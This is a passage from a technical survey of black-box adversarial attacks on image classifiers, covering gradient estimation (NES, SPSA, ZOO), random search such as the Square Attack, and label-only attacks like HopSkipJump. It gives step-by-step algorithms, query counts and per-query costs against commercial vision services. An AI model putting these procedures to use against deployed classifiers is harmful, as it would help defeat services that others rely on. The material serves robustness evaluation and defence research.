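Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, tried to keep the number of queries low. Their attack uses natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of methods that keep a probability distribution over candidate points and shift it towards better ones. As *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) explains, the general method follows the "natural" gradient, which corrects for the way the distribution is described. When the distribution is a Gaussian of fixed width around the current image, this correction only rescales the gradient. The result is almost the same as SPSA, with directions $u$ from a standard Gaussian in place of random signs:

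$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^n\big[f(x+\sigma u_i)-f(x-\sigma u_i)\big]u_i,$$

where $\sigma$ plays the part of $\delta$. The relative variance is $(d+1)/n$ instead of $(d-1)/n$, a negligible difference for images.

Ilyas and colleagues used the signs of this estimate in PGD to attack Inception-v3, an undefended ImageNet network. They allowed changes of up to 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1 and chose a random target class for each of 1,000 images. The attack reached the target on 99.2% of them, with a median of 11,550 queries. Inception-v3 takes 268,203 colour values, so this is about 2% of the queries required to estimate a single gradient coordinate by coordinate. Even if the gradient had stayed the same throughout, an estimate from the 5,775 directions of a median attack would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with the true gradient. The attack still succeeds because the scores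 of an undefended network change quickly along the gradient. The scores of a more robust network change more slowly, so the same estimate is less likely to be good enough.

Their theoretical argument for the low query count is weaker than the experiment. They state that the number of directions needed to keep the squared length of the estimated gradient close to the true one doesn't depend on $d$. This holds for the list of $n$ measured slopes, suitably scaled, but not for the gradient that the attack rebuilds from them. That gradient has a squared length about $1+(d+1)/n$ times the true one, and most of it is noise.

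Query counts matter to an outside attacker because services charge for queries or limit them. Ilyas and colleagues report that Clarifai charged at least \$2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that rate, the median attack would cost about \$22, and a million-query attack about \$2,400.

They also adapted the attack to services that return the probability of only the top class. If the target class isn't the top class, the attacker learns nothing about its score, so the attack starts from an image of the target class rather than the original. It then moves towards the original in small stages, shrinking the box of allowed changes while using NES to keep the target as the top class. It succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries, about four times as many as when the service returns all the scores.

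### ZOO and the ResNet-50 comparison

ZOO ("zeroth order optimization"), which Chen and colleagues published in 2017, returns to measuring slopes along single coordinates. It measures the slopes for a small batch of coordinates, uses Adam to update only those, and then moves on to another batch, so the attacker can take a step without measuring the whole gradient.

The 100-image ImageNet test described earlier, in which SPSA did better with a larger budget, also let Uesato and colleagues compare the three methods. The target was a ResNet-50 with 75% clean accuracy, the limit was $\epsilon=2/255$, and each attack ran for up to 300 iterations. With 2,048 slope estimates per iteration, accuracy fell to 2% under both SPSA and NES, but only to 43% under ZOO. With 256 estimates, NES left 30%, one point more than SPSA, and ZOO left 72%. (The caption of their table calls these figures success rates,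 but they are the accuracy that remained.)

SPSA and NES match closely, as expected from their variances. ZOO with 256 estimates can make only 76,800 coordinate updates in 300 iterations, which explains its result. It leaves at least 73,728 of the 150,528 values, or about 49%, at their starting point, even though the $L_\infty$ limit allows every value to change by the full $\epsilon$ at once. SPSA and NES change all the values in every iteration.

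The comparison is somewhat unfair to ZOO because Uesato and colleagues did not choose the most important coordinates first or search in a space with fewer dimensions, as ZOO's developers did on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, where ZOO can reach every coordinate quickly, all three attacks brought accuracy to 0% with fewer than 32,768 evaluations per image. The ImageNet results show that the choice of gradient-free method matters for larger images when the budget is limited. Uesato and colleagues consider the choice relatively unimportant, which is reasonable for small images or very large budgets.

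Bhagoji and colleagues found SPSA less effective than their grouped finite differences. With 8,000 queries per image, SPSA succeeded on 96.7% of MNIST images, a slightly lower rate, and needed changes about twice as large in $L_2$ norm. It was also more sensitive to $\delta$ and step size. However, they used one random direction per step, whereas Uesato and colleagues averaged thousands, and MNIST images have so few pixels that measuring slopes in groups takes few queries.

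### Choosing the trial distance

If $\delta$ is too small, rounding hides the change in the output. Bhagoji and colleagues used $\delta=0.01$ with the margin loss but needed $\delta=1$ with cross-entropy, because smaller changes to a single pixel often left the probabilities exactly the same. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\delta=1$ is the whole range. Even then, the iterative attack on one MNIST network succeeded on only 75.0% of images with cross-entropy, against 100% with the margin loss. Services that accept only 8-bit images also limit how small $\delta$ can be, since the smallest change they can receive is 1/255 of the pixel range.

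If $\delta$ is too large, the measured slopes may not describe the margin near the current point. SPSA and NES estimate the gradient of a smoothed margin, the average of $f$ over random changes of size $\delta$. Ryabchenko, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Adaptively Incorporating Directional Hints into Zeroth-Order Optimization*, quote a standard bound for Gaussian directions. If the gradient of $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the smoothed gradient differs from the true one by at most $\frac{\delta}{2}L(d+3)^{3/2}$. For CIFAR-10 images with $\delta=0.01$, this bound is about $850L$. It shows how the error can grow with $\delta$ and $d$, but it is too loose to help an attacker choose $\delta$.

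A larger $\delta$ can also help, because smoothing removes small-scale roughness that would make the exact gradient misleading. In the earlier example of gradient masking, the margin at position $t$ was $1-3t+0.06\sin(100t)$. If the attacker compares points $\delta$ on either side of $t$, the ripple changes the measured slope by at most $0.06/\delta$, so any $\delta$ above 0.02 gives the right sign everywhere. Gaussian smoothing works even better, and with $\delta=0.03$ it reduces the ripple's largest effect on the slope from 6 to about 0.07.

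This is why SPSA can break defences whose exact gradients are useless. Uesato and colleagues cite a 2001 proof that SPSA's randomness lets it reach the global minimum under certain conditions, but note that attacks on neural networks don't quite meet them. If a defence made the margin uneven over distances larger than $\delta$, SPSA's estimated slopes would mislead the attacker too.

Their own settings were $\delta=0.01$ and a learning rate of 0.01, presumably for colour values from 0 to 1, since a hundred steps of that size would hardly change an image on the scale from 0 to 255. If so, $\delta$ is 2.55/255, which exceeds the attacker's limit of 2/255 on ImageNet, so some trial points lie outside the perturbation set. The attack is still valid because only the final image has to stay within the limit.

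### Limits that grow with dimension

An attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance cannot avoid the dependence on $d$. Suppose $f$ is linear and its gradient is equally likely to point in any direction. After measuring the slope along $m$ directions, the attacker knows only the part of the gradient that lies along them. On average, this part accounts for $m/d$ of the gradient's squared length, so the best possible cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{m/d}$. For an ImageNet image and 16,384 queries, this is 0.33. SPSA reaches 0.23 with the same number of queries, so a better choice of directions could improve on it only moderately.

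Lower bounds also exist for whole optimisation runs. In 2015, Duchi, Jordan, Wainwright and Wibisono studied convex problems in which each step gets two noisy function values instead of a noisy gradient. They proved that reaching a given accuracy takes about $d$ times as many steps as with noisy gradients in the worst case, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant or logarithmic factor. The margin of a deep network isn't convex, so their theorem doesn't apply directly to attacks. Ryabchenko and colleagues describe a similar gap in the known guarantees for smooth functions that need not be convex. After $T$ steps, the bound on the gradient's squared length is proportional to $1/T$ for methods that use gradients and $d/T$ for those that don't.

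In *Prior Convictions* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry use two regularities in the gradients of image classifiers: gradients at successive steps of an attack are similar, and so are the gradient's values at neighbouring pixels. Their attack therefore carries an estimate of the gradient from step to step, and gives all the pixels in a square block the same value in that estimate. At each step it makes two new directions, one by adding a random change to the estimate and the other by subtracting the same change. It moves the image a little along each direction, compares the losses, and shifts the estimate towards the direction that worked better. They describe this as a "bandit" problem, a decision problem in which one sees the reward only of the actions one has tried.

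How much the blocks help depends on how alike neighbouring pixels really are. Blocks of 4 by 4 pixels reduce the dimension of an ImageNet image from 150,528 to 9,408. With 8,192 directions, SPSA on the blocks would have a cosine of about 0.68 with the block-averaged gradient. If averaging over blocks keeps a quarter of the gradient's squared length, the cosine with the full gradient is half of that, or 0.34, compared with 0.23 without blocks. If neighbouring values were unrelated, averaging would keep only a sixteenth, and the cosine would fall to 0.17. (Square Attack, which searches at random and never estimates a gradient, also changes square blocks.)

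### Query reuse, curvature and hints

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to get more from each query. Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, keep the results of recent queries and use them again. Their method, ZoAR, makes one query per random direction $u_k$, records the loss $y_k$, and computes

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{y_k-b}{\delta}\,u_k$$

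from the last $M$ queries, where $b$ is the average of the recorded losses. Older methods of this type subtract the loss at the current point instead of $b$. They show that the older estimate is identical to one from reinforcement learning, where researchers subtract a "baseline" from the reward to reduce variance, and they prove that an average of this kind is the best baseline for their estimator.

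Reusing old queries reduces variance without requiring extra ones, but the old queries measure the slope at earlier points. On average, the estimate equals the mean of the smoothed gradients at the last several points, so it lags behind the current gradient. Reusing queries from further back therefore helps only while the gradient changes slowly, much like the running estimate in the bandit attack.

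ZoAR was tested as an attack on one convolutional network trained on MNIST, with five runs per method. With one update rule, it cut the average number of iterations before success from 2,330 to 856, a speed-up of 2.72 times. With another, it cut the average from 6,530 to 1,100, or 5.92 times. The second speed-up is larger mostly because the attack was slower to begin with under that rule. The new baseline alone made the attack about twice as fast, but this gain wouldn't carry over to SPSA or to the NES attack, where any baseline cancels between the two queries of a pair. An MNIST image also has only 784 values, so 1,568 queries already give a nearly exact gradient. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how ZoAR would perform on images with 150,000 values.

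*Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (Qiu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two ideas to curvature. The Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, shows how the gradient changes from place to place, so an optimiser can use it to take longer steps in flat directions and shorter ones where the function bends. It has $d^2$ entries, or about 23 billion for an ImageNet image, and measuring them one by one would take a comparable number of queries. The paper's method, ZoVH, estimates the Hessian from the same random directions as the gradient, using $u_ku_k^\top$ and $\delta^2$ in place of $u_k$ and $\delta$. Each query adds information about curvature in a single direction, so a few thousand queries describe only a small part of a large Hessian. In ReLU networks, the margin has no curvature within each linear piece, so the method measures how the smoothed margin bends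 across pieces. The attack experiment also used a small MNIST network.

Ryabchenko and colleagues use outside hints about the direction of the gradient. For an attacker, the gradient of a substitute model could serve as such a hint. Given a guess $m$, they measure only how the function differs from what the guess predicts:

$$\hat g=m+\frac{f(x+\delta u)-f(x)-\delta\,m\cdot u}{\delta}\,u.$$

The estimate still equals the smoothed gradient on average, even if the hint is bad, and its variance depends on the size of the error $m-g$ instead of the size of $g$. The method converges about as fast as one with real gradients when the hints are perfect, and at the usual zeroth-order rate when they are useless. Ryabchenko and colleagues also give a version that estimates the quality of the hints from queries alone. Earlier methods searched more often along the hinted directions, which biased their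 gradient estimates, and in Ryabchenko and colleagues' experiments they stalled when the hints got worse.

A moderately good hint helps little in this form, though. Suppose a substitute's gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the target's. Even with the best scaling, the remaining error has 91% of the target gradient's squared length. With 8,192 directions on an ImageNet image, the hint raises the estimate's cosine only from 0.23 to 0.24, which is worse than the 0.3 from following the hint alone. Giving the hint more weight and the noisy correction less would raise the cosine to about 0.37 but would bias the estimate. An attacker who needs only a few good steps may well prefer the biased estimate. Ryabchenko and colleagues tested their method on simulations from fluid dynamics and chemistry, so its value for attacks on classifiers remains to be measured.

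*New Insight of Variance reduce in Zero-Order Hard-Thresholding* (2026) combines variance reduction with hard thresholding for attacks that may change only a few pixels. Hard thresholding keeps the largest entries after each step and sets the others to zero.

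## Attacks by random search

Random search uses the model's scores but never estimates a gradient. The attacker makes a random change to the image and queries the model. If the change lowers the margin, the attacker keeps it. Otherwise, the attacker discards it and tries another. This differs from sampling random points in the perturbation set because each trial starts from the changes already kept. Rastrigin described the method in 1963.

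Suppose the search attacks the linear classifier with weights $(1,-2)$ at the point $(1,0)$, with $\epsilon=0.4$. It starts at $(1.4,-0.4)$, one of the four corners of the box around the point, where the score is 2.2. Moving the first coordinate to 0.6 lowers the score to 1.4, so the attacker keeps the move. Moving the second coordinate to 0.4 lowers the score to $-0.2$, and the classifier is wrong after three queries. The version of this classifier that rounds each coordinate to the nearest tenth has the same scores at these points, so the search succeeds there too, although the gradient that PGD uses is zero.

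Random search uses each query only to check whether the margin fell, which gives less information than a measured slope. But SPSA may make thousands of small trial changes before it moves the image, while random search can make a large, lasting change with a single query.

Several earlier attacks used similar searches. GenAttack uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of perturbed images and combines and mutates the best ones. SimBA adds or subtracts one direction at a time, chosen from a fixed set of perpendicular directions. It uses each direction only once, so it can't undo a bad step. SignHunter looks only for the sign of each gradient entry, by flipping the signs of whole groups of pixels at once. It starts with coarse groups and then refines them, and the Parsimonious attack searches a grid of squares in a similar way. Another attack, from 2019, uses evolution strategies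 to choose the colours of fixed square tiles.

### The Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) lets the squares lie anywhere in the image instead of on a grid. Its attack for the $L_\infty$ norm works as follows.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour channel, add or subtract $\epsilon$ at random.
2. Choose a random position for a square with sides of $h$ pixels.
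3. For each colour channel, choose $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random. Set every pixel in the square to its original value plus that amount, and clip the result to the valid range of colours.
4. Query the model. If the margin is lower than the best so far, keep the square. Otherwise restore what was there before.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with smaller and smaller squares until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

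The square's side $h$ is $\sqrt{p\,w^2}$ rounded to the nearest whole number, where $w$ is the image width and $p$ is the share of the image that the square covers. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack halves $p$ after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. On ImageNet it starts at $p=0.05$, so on an image 224 pixels wide the squares shrink from 50 pixels a side to 3.

Under an $L_2$ limit, all the pixels share one budget, so a larger perturbation in one square leaves less for the others. The $L_2$ version therefore removes the perturbation from one square window and uses the freed budget to strengthen the perturbation in another.

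### Why corners and squares work

Successful $L_\infty$ attacks on deep networks, like those on linear classifiers, tend to find perturbations near a corner of the box, with nearly every value at $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. Searching only the corners leaves two options per colour value and removes the need to choose a step size, but it misses any adversarial example that exists only in the interior of the box.

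The square shape suits convolutional networks. Their first layer slides small filters across the image, and each output is a weighted sum over a patch of, say, 3 by 3 pixels. A change can affect this sum most if it covers the whole patch. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, the shape closest to a square contains the most whole patches. With 36 pixels, a 6-by-6 square contains 16 patches of 3 by 3, a 4-by-9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2-by-18 strip contains none.

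This argument doesn't explain why the square should have a uniform colour, since a filter whose positive and negative weights cancel hardly responds to a uniform patch. A uniform colour helps because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, which the bandit attack also exploits. Suppose the gradient is the same at every pixel of the square. If all the pixels change in the same direction, their effects add up to $h^2$ times the effect of one pixel. If the signs are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the total is only about $h$ times the effect of one pixel. For a square 50 pixels wide, the total is 2,500 times the effect of one pixel with a uniform colour and about 50 times with random signs.

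### The convergence result

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that a variant of the attack converges. Let $g$ be the loss, and suppose its gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If the search takes $T$ steps with a step size of $\gamma/\sqrt T$, then

$$\min_{t\le T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla g(x_t)\|_2\;\le\;\frac{2}{\gamma\tilde C\sqrt T}\Big(g(x_0)-\mathbb{E}\,g(x_{T+1})+\frac{\gamma^2CL}{2}\Big).$$

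The constant $C$ limits the average squared length of the random changes, and $\tilde C$ guarantees that they overlap to some degree with every direction. The bound falls towards zero as $T$ grows, so the search gets close to a point where the loss is flat, though that point need not be an adversarial example.

The theorem requires a smooth loss, which rules out ReLU networks, and a search without projection back into a perturbation set. It also requires steps that become arbitrarily small as the run gets longer, but even a one-pixel square changes colour values by $2\epsilon$.

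The Square Attack also fails the overlap condition. If the gradient were a chequerboard of $+1$ and $-1$, a uniform 2-by-2 square would not change the loss to first order. (The pattern with this property is $(-1)^{k+l}$ for row $k$ and column $l$, not $(-1)^{kl}$ as printed in the proof.) The variant that satisfies the condition draws a separate sign for every pixel in the square.

### How many queries each part saves

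To measure what each design choice contributes, Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images at $\epsilon=0.05$.

| Pixels changed | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | One per pixel and channel | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered at random | One per channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per pixel and channel | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
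| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Every version succeeded on every image, so a random search over the corners was enough to break this network. The rest of the design only saved queries, and grouping the pixels into squares saved the most. The stripes mainly helped on easy images, cutting the median from 26 queries to 11.

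They then compared the attack with earlier ones on three undefended ImageNet networks, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The average query counts include only successful attacks, which favours methods that fail on the hard images.

| Attack | Failures: Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Average queries: Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit attack | 3.4% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 957 | 727 | 394 |
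| SignHunter | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 471 | 129 | 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 197 | 73 | 31 |

On VGG-16 the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. However, the limit of 0.05 is large, equal to nearly 13 steps on the 8-bit scale. With a limit of 4/255, the attack on ResNet-50 still succeeded on 99.7% of images but took 652 queries on average, about nine times as many as at 0.05.

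*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* repeated the experiment and got similar averages of 217, 78 and 31 queries. In the same tests, NES took between 918 and 1,763 queries and failed on 6.5% to 13.2% of images. Placing several squares before each query didn't help, and with 16 squares the average on ResNet-50 rose to 194.

The advantage is smaller for targeted attacks under an $L_2$ limit, where the Square Attack failed on 33.5% of images and the bandit attack on 24.5%. Under the $L_\infty$ limit, the targeted Square Attack reached a randomly chosen class on every image, with a median of 2,859 queries on Inception-v3, compared with the median of 11,550 that Ilyas and colleagues reported for NES in much the same setting. For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin loss with cross-entropy on the target class.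 They suspect that the margin loss does worse because the strongest competing class keeps changing, so successive squares undo each other's effects.

### Models with masked gradients

Random search is most useful to an evaluator when gradients are misleading. One example is the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3. Under an $L_2$ limit, PGD is known to work badly on it because of gradient masking. At an $L_2$ radius of 2.5, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured these robust accuracies:

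| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 69.2% |
| PGD, 10 restarts | 51.3% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 36.0% |
| SignHunter | 94.9% |
| SimBA | 75.8% |
| Bandit attack | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | 2.4% |

The network's obscurity to PGD was therefore at least 33.6 percentage points, even with 100 restarts. SignHunter and SimBA missed most of the adversarial examples, and even the bandit attack left accuracy 30 points higher than the Square Attack did, so avoiding exact gradients isn't enough to find them. SignHunter failed because it searches only the corners of the largest $L_\infty$ box that fits inside the $L_2$ ball. Here that box allows each of the 784 pixels to change by $2.5/\sqrt{784}$, or about 0.09, and the network had been trained to resist changes more than three times as large.

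The results were similar for two defences that penalise large logits or large differences between the logits of different images. On the MNIST versions at $\epsilon=0.3$, a single PGD run left 62.4% and 70.6% accuracy, and 10,000 restarts lowered this to 4.1% and 5.0%. One run of the Square Attack, with at most 20,000 queries, left 6.1% and 2.6%. On the CIFAR-10 versions at 16/255, the Square Attack left 0.2% and 7.2%, compared with 0.0% and 1.7% for PGD with 100 restarts. PGD with restarts was stronger than the Square Attack on three of the four networks, but on MNIST it took far more computation.

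A third defence averages the network's outputs over random points around the input. At 8/255, its CIFAR-10 version had 88.4% accuracy under PGD but 15.8% under the Square Attack.

The attack also did well on MNIST networks that are robust under the $L_\infty$ limit they were trained for. At $\epsilon=0.3$, it left the network of Mądry and colleagues with 88.25% accuracy, compared with 88.13% for the best published attack with full access to the network. It left a TRADES network with 92.58% accuracy, while the previous best attack left 93.33%. These results took up to a million queries per image, in 50 restarts of up to 20,000 queries each. The Square Attack later became the only gradient-free member of AutoAttack.

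### Modern robust networks and vision transformers

On larger robust networks, the attack finds far fewer adversarial examples than gradient-based methods. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested it at $\epsilon=4/255$ on ImageNet networks dating from 2020 to 2024, taken from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers.

| Network | Type | Square Attack success | AutoAttack success |
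|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 20.58% | 50.53% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 16.05% | 43.84% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 8.56% | 25.95% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 8.65% | 25.98% |

This comparison understates the Square Attack's strength, because Djilani and colleagues allowed it only 1,000 queries per image, whereas AutoAttack's version allows 5,000. Even so, none of the 13 other attacks they ran without the target's gradients initially exceeded a 1.7% success rate on Swin-L. Most of those attacks relied on undefended substitute models. When Djilani and colleagues gave one of them, BASES, robust substitutes instead, its success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%.

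The Square Attack was much weaker than AutoAttack on every network, so these results show no sign of gradient masking. Results for ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were almost identical, so the attack's design around convolutional networks seems to make little difference at this level of robustness.

On undefended networks, the design matters more. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) ran the Square Attack at $\epsilon=0.05$ on the convolutional Inception-v3 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It succeeded on over 99% of images on both, with similar averages of 221 and 204 queries, so the squares evidently still work on a transformer. But the median rose from 31 queries on Inception-v3 to 102 on ViT-B/16. Krone and colleagues attribute this to the starting stripes, which Andriushchenko and colleagues had chosen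 for convolutional networks. This is plausible, since the stripes mainly speed up the easy cases, but Krone and colleagues did not try other starting patterns.

### Learned searches

The Square Attack fixes its schedule of square sizes and its way of choosing colours in advance. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) replaces them with two small neural networks. One sets the size of the next square from the number of queries used and the share of recent squares that improved the loss, so it can switch to smaller squares when few have succeeded lately. The other sets the probabilities of the eight possible colours (plus or minus $\epsilon$ in three channels), and the square's position remains random.

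Yatsura and colleagues trained both networks on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, using its gradients. They optimized only the immediate improvement in the loss, because gradients taken through thousands of random steps would be too noisy. After training, the attack uses only the target's outputs. It left robust accuracy up to 5.6% lower than the hand-designed versions did on other CIFAR-10 models, and up to 20% lower on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, though typical gains were smaller.

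*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* found that changing the size schedule by hand made little difference. When the halving points were moved, the average on ResNet-50 stayed between 74 and 92 queries. However, that network was undefended, so most attacks ended before the squares had shrunk much. On a robust network, the search often runs for thousands of queries, so the schedule has more time to affect the result.

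Krone and colleagues' attack, RIBA, moves further from random search by training two models from scratch for every image. A critic learns to predict the loss of a perturbation from the results of past queries, and an actor learns a distribution of perturbations that the critic rates highly. The critic has only six hidden units, but it has gradients, so the actor can improve 120 times between queries.

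| Target | RIBA: average queries | RIBA: median | Square Attack: average queries | Square Attack: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 107 | 50 | 147 | 67 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 239 | 66 | 221 | 31 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 311 | 79 | 204 | 102 |

RIBA was better on both measures only on the CIFAR-10 network, which Krone and colleagues also used to tune its settings. However, it used fewer queries on difficult images, averaging 2,069 on the hardest 5% for Inception-v3, compared with 2,779 for the Square Attack.

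The choice of loss mattered more than any other setting tested. RIBA maximises the margin loss, computed from the log-probabilities of the classes. Without the logarithm, the average number of queries on the CIFAR-10 network rose from 107 to 579.

On a highly ranked robust CIFAR-10 network, RIBA and PGD each succeeded on 18 of 100 images at 8/255. With so few images, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. Krone and colleagues also did not run the Square Attack on this network, so it remains open whether a learned search finds more adversarial examples than random squares on the best robust networks.

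Attackers who can change only a few pixels need a different search, because every corner of the $L_\infty$ box changes almost the whole image. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, names BruSLe as the leading method for this case. BruSLe (2024) uses Bayesian statistics to learn a mask of the pixels worth changing.

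## Attacks that see only the predicted label

The attacks described so far need a score that changes when the input changes slightly, but many deployed systems return only the predicted class. For the linear classifier with weights $(1,-2)$, every point within an $L_\infty$ distance of 1/3 of $(1,0)$ gets the label $+1$, so an attacker learns nothing from changes that small.

Label-only attacks therefore start from an input that the model already misclassifies, however different it looks from the original, and reduce its distance from the original, which the attacker can measure.

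### Distance to the boundary

Let $C$ be the predicted class, $x$ the original input with label $y$, and $v$ a direction. The boundary distance along $v$ is

$$g(v)=\inf\{\,r>0 : C(x+rv)\ne y\,\},$$

the shortest distance at which the label changes, or infinity if it never does. If every direction has length 1 in the chosen norm, the smallest value of $g$ is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, proposed minimising this distance and noted that it is usually continuous in $v$, even though the label isn't. (It can jump where a ray just grazes a misclassified region.)

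The attacker measures $g$ by binary search. Along $v=(-1,1)$, the linear classifier's score is $1-3r$, so the boundary is at $r=1/3$. One query at $r=1$ returns the wrong label, so a boundary lies between 0 and 1. The attacker then repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining interval. The label is wrong at 0.5, right at 0.25 and wrong at 0.375, so the boundary lies between 0.25 and 0.375. Ten such queries narrow the interval to between 0.3330 and 0.3340, a width of $2^{-10}<0.001$. The attacker keeps the upper end, where the label is wrong. If the attacker could see scores, two queries would be enough, since the scores at $r=0$ and $r=0.1$ give the slope of the line.

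Binary search finds the nearest adversarial example on a ray if the ray crosses the boundary only once. If the ray crosses it several times, the search still ends at an adversarial example, but perhaps not the nearest one.

### The Boundary Attack

The first label-only attack to work well on ImageNet measures no distances along rays. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, let a misclassified image wander along the boundary instead:

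1. Start from random noise that the model misclassifies or, for a targeted attack, from an image of the target class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, so that the distance to the original stays the same, and query the model.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original and query again. Keep the new point if the label is wrong there too. Otherwise go back.
4. Adjust both step sizes and repeat until the steps towards the original shrink to almost nothing.

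The method assumes that the boundary is roughly flat over the length of one step. If it is, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. When far fewer do, the attack shortens its steps.

On an undefended ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's median perturbation had an $L_2$ norm of about 0.12 (with colour values from 0 to 1), compared with 0.11 for DeepFool and 0.18 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, both of which use gradients. But the Boundary Attack averaged 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool used 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Two commercial Clarifai models, which recognise brands and celebrities, were harder to fool. Most perturbations against them averaged roughly 8 to 25 steps on the 8-bit scale, enough to leave slightly visible noise in some images.

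### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every failed step, although a failure also shows where the boundary lies. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both successes and failures to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

1. Run a binary search between the current misclassified image and the original to get a point $x_t$ just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
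2. Draw $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length 1 and query the model at $x_t+\delta u_b$. Record $\phi_b=+1$ if the label is wrong and $-1$ if it is right, and compute
$$\hat n=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\phi_b-\bar\phi)\,u_b,$$
where $\bar\phi$ is the average of the $\phi_b$.
3. Step from $x_t$ along $\hat n$, deeper into the misclassified region. Start with a step of $1/\sqrt t$ times the distance to the original, and halve it until the label is wrong.
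4. Go back to step 1. The number of directions starts at 100 and grows with $\sqrt t$.

Next to a flat boundary, $u_b$ leads to a wrong label exactly when it points partly towards the misclassified side. Adding the directions that lead to a wrong label and subtracting the others therefore gives a vector that, on average, points straight across the boundary. For $d$ input values and $B$ directions, its cosine with the true perpendicular is about $1/\sqrt{1+\pi d/(2B)}$. With 100 directions, this is 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.02 for an ImageNet image. Per query, the estimate is slightly better than SPSA's, which needs two queries per direction. Here one query is enough, because the score at the boundary is already known to be zero and the label shows whether it rises or falls along $u_b$.

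This works only very close to the boundary. A random step of length $\delta$ typically moves the point only $\delta/\sqrt d$ towards or away from the boundary, so if $x_t$ is much further away than that, nearly all the queries return the same label. Chen and colleagues set $\delta$ to $1/d$ of the distance to the original and run the binary search to a relative precision of $d^{-3/2}$. The search takes 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for an ImageNet image. For a CIFAR-10 image at a distance of 2 from the original, the random changes alter a typical colour value by less than 1/300 of an 8-bit step. A service that accepts only 8-bit images would round them away unless the attacker chose a larger $\delta$.

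The attack assumes a smooth boundary, but a ReLU network's boundary has kinks. Chen and colleagues prove that the attack converges to a point where the line to the original input meets the boundary at a right angle, but only with exact gradients and with steps that shrink slightly faster than those the attack uses.

They compared the attack with the Boundary Attack and with OPT, the method of Cheng and colleagues. These are median $L_2$ distances for untargeted attacks on undefended ResNets:

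| Attack | CIFAR-10: 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | ImageNet: 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

A distance of 0.84 on ImageNet is about half an 8-bit step per colour value. Targeted attacks were much harder, and HopSkipJump's median distance was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

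Parts of this method are older than the research on adversarial examples. In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) trace the binary search and the gradient estimate at the boundary to attacks on digital watermark detectors from 1997 onwards, and call HopSkipJump very similar to one of those attacks, from 2006.

### Searching over directions

OPT minimises $g(v)$ directly, estimating the gradient from random directions as a score-based attack does. It assumes that $g$ is smooth enough for the measured slopes to be useful. Each slope is calculated from the difference between two boundary distances, so it would take about 20 queries with the ten-query search above. The search often has to be finer than that because the two distances are nearly equal.

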